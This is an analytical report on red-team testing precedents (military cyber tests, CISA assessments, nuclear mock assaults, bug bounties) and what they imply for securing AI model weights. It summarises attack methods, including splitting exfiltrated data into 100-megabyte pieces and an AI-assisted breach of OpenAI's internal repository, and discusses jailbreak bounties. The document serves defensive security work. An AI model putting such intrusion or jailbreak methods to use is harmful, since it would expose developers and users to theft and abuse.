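*AI Integrity* cites the exercise as a model for its proposed tests of AI developers, which are meant to create similar momentum for reform. The tests might well get executives' attention. But the Pentagon was reorganising its own defences, and nobody in government has the same authority over a private AI company.

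### Weapons that testers took over in a day

Twenty years later, military testers were still breaking into weapon systems with simple methods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed reports of tests on new weapon systems between 2012 and 2017. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) found that nearly all the major programmes that had operational tests in those years had flaws that could stop the weapon from performing its mission.

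In one test, a two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

One Pentagon test official told GAO that these times are a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary could spend months or years on a system. They are better evidence of who could get in. Two people working for a day is less effort than the several weeks RAND expects from an OC2 attacker. Some testers had inside information that such an attacker would lack, but a team clearly doesn't need a state's resources to show that a state would succeed.

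The defenders often failed to notice the testers. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity easy to spot. One system's intrusion detector detected the testers' activity, but it always showed red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

GAO also describes a system that used a standard control, limiting each user's access according to their role. An assessor could have correctly recorded that this control was in place. But the system sent its internal messages without encryption, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

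Some of the flaws were already known. In one case, the programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but hadn't put it in place, and they blamed a contractor for this. In another case, testers exploited 10 flaws found in earlier assessments. These two examples don't show how often programmes ignored assessment results.

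Programmes can have good reasons to delay patches. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. A faulty patch is much more dangerous in an aircraft than in an email system.

### Why officials dismissed the results

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. They based this view on the controls they had applied. Officials at one agency were confident but could point only to a list of controls, not test results.

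Some officials whose systems had been tested said the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an adversary would. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra access made up for this. Gekker and colleagues make the same argument for leg-ups.

The officials' objection was reasonable in principle, since giving testers an advantage is fair only if a real attacker could plausibly get it too. But the tests were also too easy on the weapon systems. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Another weapon system ran partly on a contractor's corporate network, which the testers weren't allowed to attack.

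An AI developer could make the same complaint after a bad result. Suppose testers start with a researcher's login and reach the model weights in a week. The company could say that no spy would have had the login. The company would find this much harder to say if it had agreed before the test that a state could recruit a researcher, and had written down what it would conclude if the testers succeeded.

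Written requirements also helped get the tests done. Until about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity tests by arguing that their weapons had no cybersecurity requirements to evaluate. Congress later ordered the Pentagon to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019.

### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA can test civilian federal agencies without permission or warning. In its SILENTSHIELD assessments, a red team imitates a state's hackers for months, then reveals itself and works with the defenders. CISA began one of these assessments at a large, unnamed agency in early 2023 and published the findings in July 2024 (CISA 2024).

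The team got in twice, once through a web server with a known flaw that the agency hadn't patched and once through a phishing email. It then found a file of passwords that a former employee had left. Two of the passwords were for accounts with powerful privileges and hadn't been changed for more than eight years. The team eventually controlled the agency's whole Windows network, including its most sensitive servers, and used a trusted connection to get into another organisation's network. CISA notes that audits and regular assessments rarely test such connections, partly because of legal agreements and questions about who owns the networks.

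After five months, the agency's security centre still didn't appear to be investigating, so CISA told it about the attack. Some system administrators had spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on their servers, but the security centre knew nothing about it.

The agency already had many of the controls that an assessor would look for:

| What the agency had | Why it didn't stop the team |
|---|---|
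| Software to detect malicious programs on its computers | It caught several of the team's tools, but staff didn't always review the alerts |
| A system for managing accounts and passwords | It blocked some common attacks, but the agency had never enrolled some powerful accounts in it |
| Firewalls | Staff had accidentally misconfigured or disabled several |
| Logs of network activity | The agency kept them for only 60 to 90 days and left some important data unanalysed |
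| Separate servers for different kinds of administrator | Some administrators shared a server anyway, and the team stole a session there |

A good auditor might have found some of these problems, such as the accounts missing from the password system. But an assessor who only asked whether the agency had each control could have marked every one as present.

The agency also had internal red teams, and its defenders were used to catching the particular methods those teams relied on. CISA's team used different methods and got past nearly all of the agency's detection rules. OpenAI's monitoring could likewise end up catching only a narrow range of methods if its own models do most of the attacking.

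The agency's first response to the findings was slow. CISA told a few trusted staff at the agency about the unpatched web server soon after getting in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch and didn't thoroughly investigate the affected servers.

The agency did much better once the testers worked alongside it. The testers met the defenders every week for three months but withheld the details of their tools, so the defenders had to learn to find intruders in general rather than search for a list of files. The agency got faster at responding to known techniques. It deleted more than 30% of its service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, and had changed over 85% of the service account passwords by the time CISA published its report. It also rebuilt clusters of servers from scratch. This is only one case, and CISA wrote the report with the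 agency, but it suggests that testers can get a lot fixed by staying to help.

### An operator that knew about the flaw

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a three-month test of a critical infrastructure operator, which had asked for it. The team got in through old software that the operator had already had several chances to fix:

1. The operator's security staff warned management about the software, and management accepted the risk.
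2. The operator invited outsiders to report flaws, and one of them used the software to break in.
3. This helped the security staff get management's support for a firewall to protect the software, but they set it only to watch for attacks, not to block them.
4. CISA's team found the same software. It also found a hidden way to run commands on the server, which the earlier outsider had probably left behind, and got in that way.

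The second step, a successful attack test, persuaded management to act. But nobody properly checked whether the repair worked, so the security hole remained open even though the operator had a firewall to show an assessor. The test had also apparently made the server less secure. An AI developer should require testers to list everything they install, and have someone else confirm that it has been removed.

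Some of the operator's defences held. After CISA reported how the team had got in, the defenders removed most of the team's access before the organisers asked them to stand down so that the test could continue. The team also cracked none of the passwords for the 115 service accounts it targeted, which CISA credits to the operator's password policy.

CISA's team then staged 13 events to see how the operator would react. In one, it tried to send a gigabyte of dummy data out of the network. Something, probably a proxy server, blocked the first attempt, so the team successfully sent the data in 100-megabyte pieces. Staff cut the connection hours later. By the same method, a thief could copy two terabytes of model weights in 20,000 pieces. A cap on the total flow of data, like the one in the SL5 draft, would at least slow the thief down, but a limit on the size of each transfer wouldn't stop him.

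In another event, the team created new accounts with administrator powers. The operator had an alert for this, but it was switched off. Staff switched it on, the team tried again, and the alert worked. An equally simple retest would have shown that the firewall was monitoring traffic without blocking it.

CISA (2023) describes an earlier test in which the defenders did worse. An infrastructure operator with a "mature" security posture never noticed the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. However, multifactor authentication prompts kept the team out of one sensitive system, and the team ran out of time to reach another. Three published tests are too few to show how common these failures are.

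### How well the testers can imitate a top state

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports to Congress every year and has repeatedly warned that military red teams fall short of the best state attackers. According to MeriTalk, the office said in its fiscal 2018 report that the teams sometimes found it harder to break in than before, but that defences weren't improving faster than foreign adversaries were.

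The later reports are similar:

- For fiscal 2021, the office said the teams lacked the people and resources to routinely imitate sophisticated attacks by near-equal powers, according to Breaking Defense (2022).
- For fiscal 2022, it blamed "persistent resource and personnel shortfalls", as DefenseScoop's *Rapid loss of talent contributing to DOD cyber shortfalls* reports.
- For fiscal 2023, DOT&E said it had imitated more advanced adversaries in selected exercises, but that the teams needed more resources as commanders asked for greater realism.
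- For fiscal 2024, it said testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies, including cyber warfare, according to Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*.

The office's complaint is plausible, though the office has an incentive to ask for more money. Private companies have hired away red team members while demand for the teams has grown, according to a DOT&E report that Federal News Network quotes.

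This shortfall matters little when a team can get in by guessing a password, but it matters more once defences are good enough for attacks to fail. An AI developer that fixed its basic weaknesses would soon reach this point, even if government teams were testing it.

The test office has also shrunk. In May 2025, it oversaw 173 weapon programmes, but 90 came off the list after an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of these programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. GAO found gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare. Fewer people are now checking what red-team tests find, though none of this shows that the red teams themselves got smaller.

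CISA's capacity is harder to judge, because the simulated intrusions that eWeek described in August 2026 don't show how many teams it has or how many requests it turns down.

### Making a developer repair what testers find

Finding flaws doesn't give testers the power to get them fixed. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E repeated recommendations that it had made to Cyber Command in each of the previous two years. DOT&E couldn't get prompt action even from Cyber Command, which was created partly because of a red team exercise.

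Management at an AI developer could accept a risk much as the infrastructure operator's management did. Suppose testers find that too many engineers can reach the machines that manage the weight store, and that fixing this would interrupt a training run for three weeks. The delay would be expensive, and the weights might never be stolen. Companies reasonably accept some risks, but a thief could use the weights against people who had no say in the decision, so management is likely to accept more risk than those people would want.

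The weapon programme that fixed 1 flaw in 20 evidently faced no consequence strong enough to make it fix the rest before the next test. Somebody outside an AI company should therefore be able to overrule its management on the most serious findings. A regulator could order repairs by law, a government customer could refuse to buy until the company made them, and a certifier could suspend a certificate if an urgent flaw stayed open past its deadline.

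Outsiders would also need a way to check whether the developer was making the repairs. Each new red team could start by retrying the previous team's attacks, and the developer could publish the share of serious flaws that were still exploitable. For that weapon programme, the figure for all flaws would have been 95%. Publishing the figure wouldn't tell a thief how to get in, and testers could produce it within the first few days of a test. A developer could still lower it with narrow patches, so the new team should also try obvious variations on the old attacks.

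## Mock assaults on nuclear sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants in the United States and can order them to shut down. AI developers have no comparable regulator. Since 2005, federal law has also required the NRC to hold mock armed attacks on the plants at least every three years. The nuclear industry has long wanted more control over these exercises, and in 2026 the NRC agreed to hand over most of it.

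### The attacker a plant must defeat

A plant doesn't have to be secure against everyone. It has to defeat the design basis threat, a written description of an attacker that has been in the rules since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The current text, in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, includes:

- Well-trained attackers, possibly with military skills, who are willing to kill or die and know which equipment to hit.
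- One group or several, entering at one point or several.
- Automatic weapons, explosives, and vehicles for land and water.
- An insider who passes on information, disables alarms or joins the attack.
- A bomb in a vehicle or boat, possibly combined with the assault.
- A cyberattack.

The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or mention aircraft. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the NRC raised the assumed size of the attacking force after the September 2001 attacks but never required defences against jets or drones. He works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has campaigned for stricter nuclear security.

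Power reactors have to defend against sabotage. Two fuel facilities that handle material such as highly enriched uranium also have to prevent theft. An AI developer would need a threat description that covers both, since an attacker might want to corrupt a model or copy it.

RAND's OC levels describe attackers too, but no law specifies which of them a developer must be able to stop. A design basis threat would set that requirement and settle some of the arguments that follow a bad test. Pentagon officials could dismiss red-team results by saying that the testers had inside information, but a nuclear plant owner can't object to an insider in principle, because the design basis threat already includes one. A design basis threat for AI developers might specify ten experienced hackers who work for three months and start with a researcher's login and one zero-day.

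### How a mock assault works

The NRC has run these "force-on-force" exercises since 1991, with a long break after September 2001 while it redesigned them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Background on NRC’s Force-on-Force Program* describes the procedure before the latest changes:

1. Inspectors spend a week at the plant. They tour the site, study its defence plan and play out attacks on a model.
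2. They write the attack scenarios with advice from serving members of US special operations forces.
3. Over the next two weeks, the mock attackers rehearse and the plant prepares. The plant can challenge anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.
4. The attackers and guards fight with blanks and laser equipment. The attackers try to "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor core or loss of cooling water from the spent fuel pool.
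5. The inspectors grade the result.

| Grade | What happened |
|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the defence plan and protected the target set |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" part of the target set, but not all of it |
| Ineffective | The defence failed, and the attackers could "destroy" the whole target set |
| Indeterminate | A problem with the exercise itself made the result unreliable |

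During a mock assault, the plant's normal guards stay on duty to protect against a real attack, while a second group of guards takes part in the exercise. Everyone knows when the mock attack is coming, so the exercise can't test whether a tired guard would notice intruders on an ordinary night.

An AI developer could keep its tests more of a surprise than a nuclear site can by telling only a small control team, as banks do, because there is little risk of someone being shot by mistake.

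### What the exercises have found

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises at 18 sites in 2025. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Each year from 2018 to 2025 had between zero and two ineffective exercises.

The early results were much worse. By 1998, according to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 plants, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, even though owners had strengthened their security beforehand. These figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones, because they count plants rather than exercises and the NRC has since redesigned the test. Plants have also had decades to learn what to expect. But at least some of the improvement is probably real, since Lyman, a persistent critic of the NRC, agrees that security has improved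 significantly.

NRC staff write that the exercises still reveal weaknesses they can't readily see in security plans and other documents. In some exercises, for instance, inspectors saw that guards needed to move and identify targets differently to avoid shooting one another. Such findings are good evidence for testing by attack, because they come from plants that the NRC inspects regularly and whose security plans it has approved.

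Every ineffective exercise between 2018 and 2025 led to only a "green" finding, the lowest category, which means very low security significance. The plant still had to correct the weakness and take temporary precautions where appropriate. Even so, the rating seems odd for a defence that failed against the attacker it was required to defeat.

The mock assaults mainly test guards, barriers and alarms. The NRC inspects cybersecurity separately, and those inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. The NRC expects that number to fall as the plants' programmes mature, and it is moving the inspections from every two years to every three. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) acknowledges that the change could delay the discovery of problems that plants miss. The cybersecurity inspections are the more relevant precedent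 for an AI developer, and good results in the mock assaults are little evidence of how well plants do in them.

### Attacks by an enemy of the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts applicants for a plant licence from taking measures specifically to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The commission's new licensing rules for advanced reactors, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*, contain the same exemption.

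The company is responsible for defending against the attacker described in the design basis threat, and the government for defending against enemies of the state. NRC officials said at a public meeting in March 2026 that national security agencies take the primary role on terrorism at Pilgrim, a closed nuclear plant in Massachusetts, according to NEPM's *In Plymouth visit, feds field questions on Pilgrim nuclear plant inspections* (2026).

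The boundary is not always clear, because the exemption depends on who the attackers are, while the design basis threat depends on what they can do. A small team of commandos sent by a foreign government with rifles and explosives might fit both descriptions. The guards would have to fight the team either way, since they couldn't check who had sent it. The exemption probably matters more for attacks that no private guard force could resist, such as a missile strike.

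The arrangement also depends on the government meeting its own responsibilities. On the night of 24 March 2026, staff at the Byron plant in Illinois saw a drone over the protected area, and drone activity continued for more than two hours. They contacted the FBI, the aviation authority and the county sheriff, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed its log entry with the incident unresolved. The drone activity wasn't necessarily an attack, but the company still had no explanation for it after reporting it to the right agencies.

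The same exemption would work badly for AI developers because it would excuse them from defending against foreign states, the attackers governments worry about most. It would also rely on a government response that might never come. A state that copies model weights may go unnoticed for years, and spying rarely leads to war, whereas an armed assault on a reactor is hard to miss and a state that ordered one would risk war. The government also can't defend the weights from outside the company, because the company controls the network they are stored on.

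It would make more sense to divide responsibility by the attacker's capability. The developer could be responsible for stopping OC3 attackers and most OC4 operations with its own resources. Against OC5 attackers, the government would supply what a private company can't easily get, such as thorough staff vetting, intelligence about foreign services and warnings of secret software flaws. The developer would still have to build the isolated network and pay for most of it. Testers could assume that an OC5 attacker had already got past the outer defences.

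Developers would probably also want protection from penalties if an OC5 operation succeeded. If that protection depended on the thief's identity, a company that lost its weights through an unpatched server could avoid the penalties by blaming a foreign state. It would be better for protection to depend on whether the company had every required defence in place. The company would then be at fault for the unpatched server even if a state might have got in another way.

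### How the industry gained control of the test

According to Lyman, the failures of the 1990s embarrassed plant owners, who pressed the NRC to end the programme. The NRC ended it in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal objection. The NRC brought the programme back after the dispute reached the press.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) watched. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Lyman says that the NRC was about to accept the proposal when the September 2001 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. In 2005, Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to run exercises.

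Lyman took part in these disputes, so his account of them is partisan. But the NRC's own papers document the later changes:

| | 1990s | 2025 | Current cycle, 2026 to 2028 | Planned after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the attackers | NRC | Teams managed by the industry, with NRC oversight | Teams managed by the industry, with NRC oversight | The plant |
| Who writes the scenario | NRC | NRC | The plant if it wishes, with NRC approval | The plant |
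| Who runs the exercise | NRC | NRC | NRC | The plant, while the NRC observes |

Even before the latest changes, the industry managed the mock attackers. NEI administered one team, and Entergy and NextEra, two companies that own reactors, administered the other. In July 2025, while managing one of the teams, NEI asked the NRC to stop leading the exercises altogether. An attacker who embarrassed a plant was creating a problem for the organisation that managed his team. This doesn't show that any attacker held back, and NRC inspectors and special operations advisers oversaw the teams to prevent it.

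In February 2026, NRC staff proposed further changes. They wanted to stop using the words "effective" and "ineffective", which King says had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. A failed exercise would no longer count as a finding by itself, because simulations and time-outs can distort the result. The staff also planned to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through unattended openings.

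Another change would limit how difficult a scenario can be. The industry would develop a scoring system that capped how many features of the design basis threat the attackers could combine, and the NRC would evaluate it. The staff reasoned that a private guard force should face a challenging but reasonable test. Real attackers, though, could use an insider, a truck bomb and a second assault team on the same night. An equivalent rule for an AI developer would let a red team use a stolen login or a zero-day, but not both.

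The NRC's staff wanted two exercises at each inspection, because one might end quickly or test only a single route. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision to keep one, and to move after the current cycle to watching a single exercise run by the plant. Lyman says the staff hadn't offered that option, and he doubts it is legal. Under the law, the Commission "shall conduct" evaluations that include these exercises and shall mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

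The NRC had three main protections against such conflicts: independent attackers, standard equipment and scenarios that it wrote itself. According to its background paper, it doesn't use them when it observes a plant's own exercise. Switching to these exercises will therefore leave the NRC without its main protections unless it adds new ones. The commissioners told staff to plan the transition by June 2028, and to respond promptly if security declines significantly. But a decline would be harder to notice if each plant designed its own test.

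The NRC says the changes reflect strong security at the plants, and that replacing pass-or-fail grading with a focus on learning will greatly reduce worries about conflicts of interest, according to Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*. The second argument has some force, because a plant has less reason to rig a test that it can't fail. The Bank of England's tests have no pass mark either, but British regulators supervise them closely, and the bank being tested doesn't run the attack itself.

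The public will also learn less. The yearly report to Congress has given the number of failures but kept the details of each weakness secret. King says the report will need a new format because the NRC will no longer make formal decisions about outcomes. Outsiders might not find out if nearly half the plants failed again, as they did in the 1990s.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is giving up control of its mock assaults just as it proposes rules that would make them more important. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would replace many detailed physical security rules with performance standards. The whole proposal, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save the industry an estimated $557 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years. An inspector can check a detailed rule by counting cameras or measuring a fence, but checking a performance standard requires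 a convincing test, and the NRC's existing test is the mock assault.

### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The NRC also has resident inspectors, who work at a plant instead of visiting it every year or two, so they can check security continuously without a mock attack. A resident inspector might notice that an alarm has been broken for a week or that too few guards turned up for the night shift, but she can't tell from watching the guards whether they would defeat attackers.

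Since July 2026, resident inspectors have done some security checks that specialists used to do. They are at the plant all year, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Security Operations* (2026) budgets only 16 to 24 hours a year for these checks. They may also notice other problems as they walk around. Lyman says resident inspectors are already overworked and lack specialised security training, while King says they will need only limited training for the new checks.

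It is also hard to keep inspectors independent. They serve a limited tour at each site, and in 2025 the commissioners voted on a proposal to lengthen it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2025 Commission Papers*. A longer tour gives inspectors more time to learn how a complicated plant works, but also more time to become friends with the people they inspect. An examiner inside an AI company would face the same problem, and might also hope to work there later.

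An examiner at an AI company would need to read access records and lists of recent changes, and be able to ask engineers why they made those changes. A contractor's access to the weights can't be spotted by walking past a server, the way an open gate can be spotted by walking through a power plant. The NRC does something a little like this for intrusion detectors, with plants reporting every quarter how often the detectors were working and inspectors checking the figures.

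### What changes too quickly at an AI developer

A reactor's walls, pumps and control room stay in roughly the same place for decades, so inspectors can list the target sets and plan attacks on them, and a good result can remain informative for some time. At an AI developer, inspectors would have to update the list whenever somebody copied the weights, and a good result could be out of date the next day.

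The threat to AI developers also changes faster than the threat to nuclear sites. Armed groups have improved, for example by using drones, but a squad with rifles and explosives poses much the same threat as it did ten years ago. AI models can get much better at hacking within months, as OpenAI's test scores showed in 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which revised the description of the attacker, came out more than five years after the September 2001 attacks. The NRC can act sooner by sending orders to its licensees, and an AI regulator would need to use that sort of power routinely. It might keep the general description of the attacker in a public rule and list the current number of hackers, their tools and their initial access in a confidential annex, revised every few months.

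## Bug bounties

A bug bounty offers to pay anyone who finds a security flaw, and the offer stands for months or years. Attacks can therefore come at any time, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant knows when the mock attackers will arrive. A bounty is probably the cheapest way to have strangers attack a company continuously, but the company gives up most of its control over who they are. Bounty hunters also seldom work like spies, and bounty rules forbid much of what spies do.

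### Payment only for results

OpenAI runs its programme with Bugcrowd, a platform that manages reports and payments. OpenAI's rules there, in a version older than its latest pay rises, set out the usual steps:

1. OpenAI publishes a scope, which tells hunters which systems they may test.
2. It promises safe harbour, a form of legal protection, to anyone who follows the rules.
3. A hunter who finds a flaw reports it promptly and keeps the details secret.
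4. Staff triage the report, which means checking that the flaw is real and rating its severity.
5. OpenAI fixes the flaw and pays according to the severity.

Only the first person to report a flaw gets credit for it, and findings that are merely informative earn nothing.

Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne. It rejects any report that isn't detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the problem. It asks for one flaw per report unless the hunter has to combine several to show the harm, and it pays only once for duplicates. Hunters must also add their HackerOne name to every request they send to Anthropic's systems. This helps the company distinguish hunters from attackers, but it means that the programme reveals little about whether the security staff would notice an intruder whose requests weren't labelled.

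Bug bounties are hard to satisfy with paperwork because they pay for results. Auditors and ordinary penetration testers collect the same fee whether or not they find anything, but a bounty hunter who reports that the controls looked satisfactory earns nothing. Having mostly lenient or lazy hunters doesn't help the company much either, because a single good one can still find the flaw.

### Bounties for jailbreaks

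AI developers also pay for jailbreaks, through programmes that are easy to confuse with those for security flaws. OpenAI's security rules exclude jailbreaks on the grounds that they are not separate bugs that an engineer can directly fix. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second public programme for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). This programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks that only make the model rude.

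The larger rewards are for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards consistently across many topics. Anthropic once offered up to $25,000 for one on an unreleased system (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). It now has a permanent programme for its released models (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 and made that private programme permanent too (OpenAI, 2026).

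That is more than the $30,000 base payment OpenAI now offers for most critical security flaws in ChatGPT. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise large payments to hackers even if most of the money was for tricking the model rather than finding security flaws.

### How a company can hollow out a bounty

The simplest way for a developer to limit a bug bounty is to narrow its scope. TechTarget reported that OpenAI's programme, when it opened in 2023, excluded attacks that used stolen logins or deceived staff. OpenAI had good reason for this, since a help desk could not function if thousands of strangers phoned it under false names. But testers of British banks keep finding weak passwords and help desks that are easily deceived, so the scope left out some of the most likely ways for an attacker to get in.

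Triage gives the company more discretion. Under its rules, OpenAI can change a flaw's severity rating, and therefore the payment, at its "sole discretion", though it promises to explain any downgrade. A company that took months to answer reports, or rated most flaws as minor, would soon lose its best bug hunters even if its published terms stayed the same.

One remedy would be to have someone else rate the flaws as well. Anthropic does something similar on its public dashboard of flaws its models have found in other people's software, where visitors can filter by the model's own rating, an outside security firm's, or the software maintainer's. If a developer did the same for reports about its own systems, outsiders could see how often it had rated a flaw lower than the outside firm did.

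The last problem is secrecy. Hunters may not publish until OpenAI authorises it, which it aims to do within 90 days. According to TechTarget, researchers have long resented such terms because they deny hunters credit and let companies fix flaws silently. The terms also prevent customers from telling a programme that received fifty serious reports last year from one that received none. OpenAI has since reduced this problem. Under its November 2025 policy, it records flaws reported by outsiders in the public list that the whole industry uses (OpenAI, 2025).

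Anthropic sets a stricter deadline for other companies to fix flaws than it has promised to meet itself. From January 2027, it will give them 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws that its models find, before it publishes them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that the new deadline doesn't generally cover bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic. Anthropic's bounty would be much better evidence of its security if it accepted the same deadline for its own systems.

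### What OpenAI pays

| | Ordinary awards | Most for an exceptional flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $200 to $6,500 | $20,000 |
| March 2025 | $200 to $6,500, with temporary bonuses | $100,000 |
| November 2026 | Up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |

OpenAI itself announced the increase to $100,000. The November figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), which also reports that the midpoints of the payout ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

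The bonuses multiply one another. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The total of $171,925 implies another 1.15 for the most loyal hunters:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

OpenAI's highest base payment hasn't changed since March 2025, but its ordinary awards, which had been low, have. In OpenAI's example, the payment for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Punto Informatico reports that the firm Parameter Labs had received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. OpenAI's example of a flaw that would earn the full $171,925 also exposes other people's conversations, though Volný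 (2026) stresses that this example is hypothetical. OpenAI might have rated the flaw Parameter Labs reported as less serious.

The loyalty bonus gives a hunter who is close to the top tier a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and not dispute a low rating, which brings back a little of the dependence that bounties otherwise avoid.

### Three days to OpenAI's internal code

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into one of OpenAI's internal code repositories while taking part in its bounty programme. They started with OpenAI's community forum, which ran on another company's software, Discourse. A specially made image file let them take control of the forum's server, where they collected the tokens that kept users logged in. Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI’s systems* says that some of these tokens belonged to OpenAI employees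 and also worked for ChatGPT. The researchers reached the repository through an employee's account.

It reportedly holds important software and algorithmic material, though probably no model weights. A thief looking for research insights might well start there.

The whole attack took less than 72 hours, according to India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*, and the AI models cost under $3,000, according to Kanchwala's (2026) *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*. RAND's OC2 attacker, a professional hacker who works alone for several weeks, would have enough time and money for this. However, these three researchers were specialists, and they used a version of Claude that Anthropic reserves for vetted security workers.

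OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side in about 14 hours, which is very good compared with the more than two weeks that the federal agency CISA tested took to install a patch. But OpenAI paid Hacktron only $6,500 and said the flaw in Discourse was outside the bounty's scope. A bounty hunter motivated only by money might never have looked at the forum software, although the attack couldn't have started without it. Cathedral's researchers also got into Anthropic through other companies' software, so a bounty limited to the developer's own code excludes a route that has worked against both companies.

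The researchers stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive material, as OpenAI's rules require, and proved their access by proposing a harmless change to a document. The rule is sensible, but it meant nobody learned what a thief could have reached from there.

### Outbidding a state

OpenAI's maximum bounty of $172,000 is less than 2% of the $10 million budget that RAND assumes for an OC4 operation. A state-sponsored group running such an operation could pay a bug hunter five times that bounty for a single flaw and still have over 90% of its budget left.

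Most hunters wouldn't sell to it, and the bounty doesn't have to match the state's price to keep the rest honest. A hunter who cares only about her own interests should prefer the bounty *B* if

*B* > *pV* − *c*

where *V* is the state's offer, *p* is the chance that it really pays, and *c* is what she would give up to avoid prison and a bad conscience. Suppose a broker offers $2 million for a way into the weight store. She thinks there is an even chance that he will pay, and would give up $400,000 to stay out of trouble. A bounty of more than $600,000 would win her over, about three and a half times OpenAI's maximum. A hunter who lives in the buyer's country, trusts him completely and has nothing to fear from the police would want more than $2 million.

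A frontier developer could afford $2 million for one flaw, but it has to pay for every flaw that hunters report, while the state needs to buy only one. If thirty hunters each found a different flaw, the bill would be $60 million. An OC5 operation, with up to $1 billion to spend, could also raise its offer. Very large payments could also tempt an engineer to plant a flaw and split the money with a friend who reports it.

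No realistic bounty can stop a determined state from buying flaws, but a bounty can shorten the time they stay useful, because an honest hunter may find the same flaw and report it. This used to seem unlikely, but Anthropic argued, when explaining its shorter deadlines, that a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. If that is right, a state should expect the flaws it buys to stop working sooner and should pay less for them.

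### What hunters can't or won't test

Bug bounties do not cover much of what a state would try. No company will invite strangers to bribe its researchers, burgle its data centres or tamper with its chips on the way from the factory. Less obviously, bounties also do not test for long-term access. Because they pay only for the first report of a flaw, hunters hurry to report what they find, whereas a spy may wait quietly inside a network for two years.

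A developer could get more out of its bug bounty by offering a large prize for copying a dummy file from the system that stores its model weights. The prize would give hunters a reason to look for a complete route to the weights instead of stopping at the first vulnerability they find. The company would have to let them go further than bounty rules usually allow, so it would probably admit only people it had vetted. The program would then be a red team paid by results, which might work well.

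### The flood of AI-written reports

AI lets people who know little about security produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. In January 2026, the open-source project curl ended its bounty because it was getting too many unreliable reports, many of them written with AI, according to Clubic. According to SecurityWeek, Google has also temporarily stopped taking reports of product flaws through its open-source programme, though that may have had a different cause.

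Bad reports take almost no effort to send but considerable effort to check. If a developer received 1,000 reports a month, 20 of them real, and each took two hours to check, triage would occupy about twelve full-time engineers. A report of a serious flaw might wait weeks behind the false ones.

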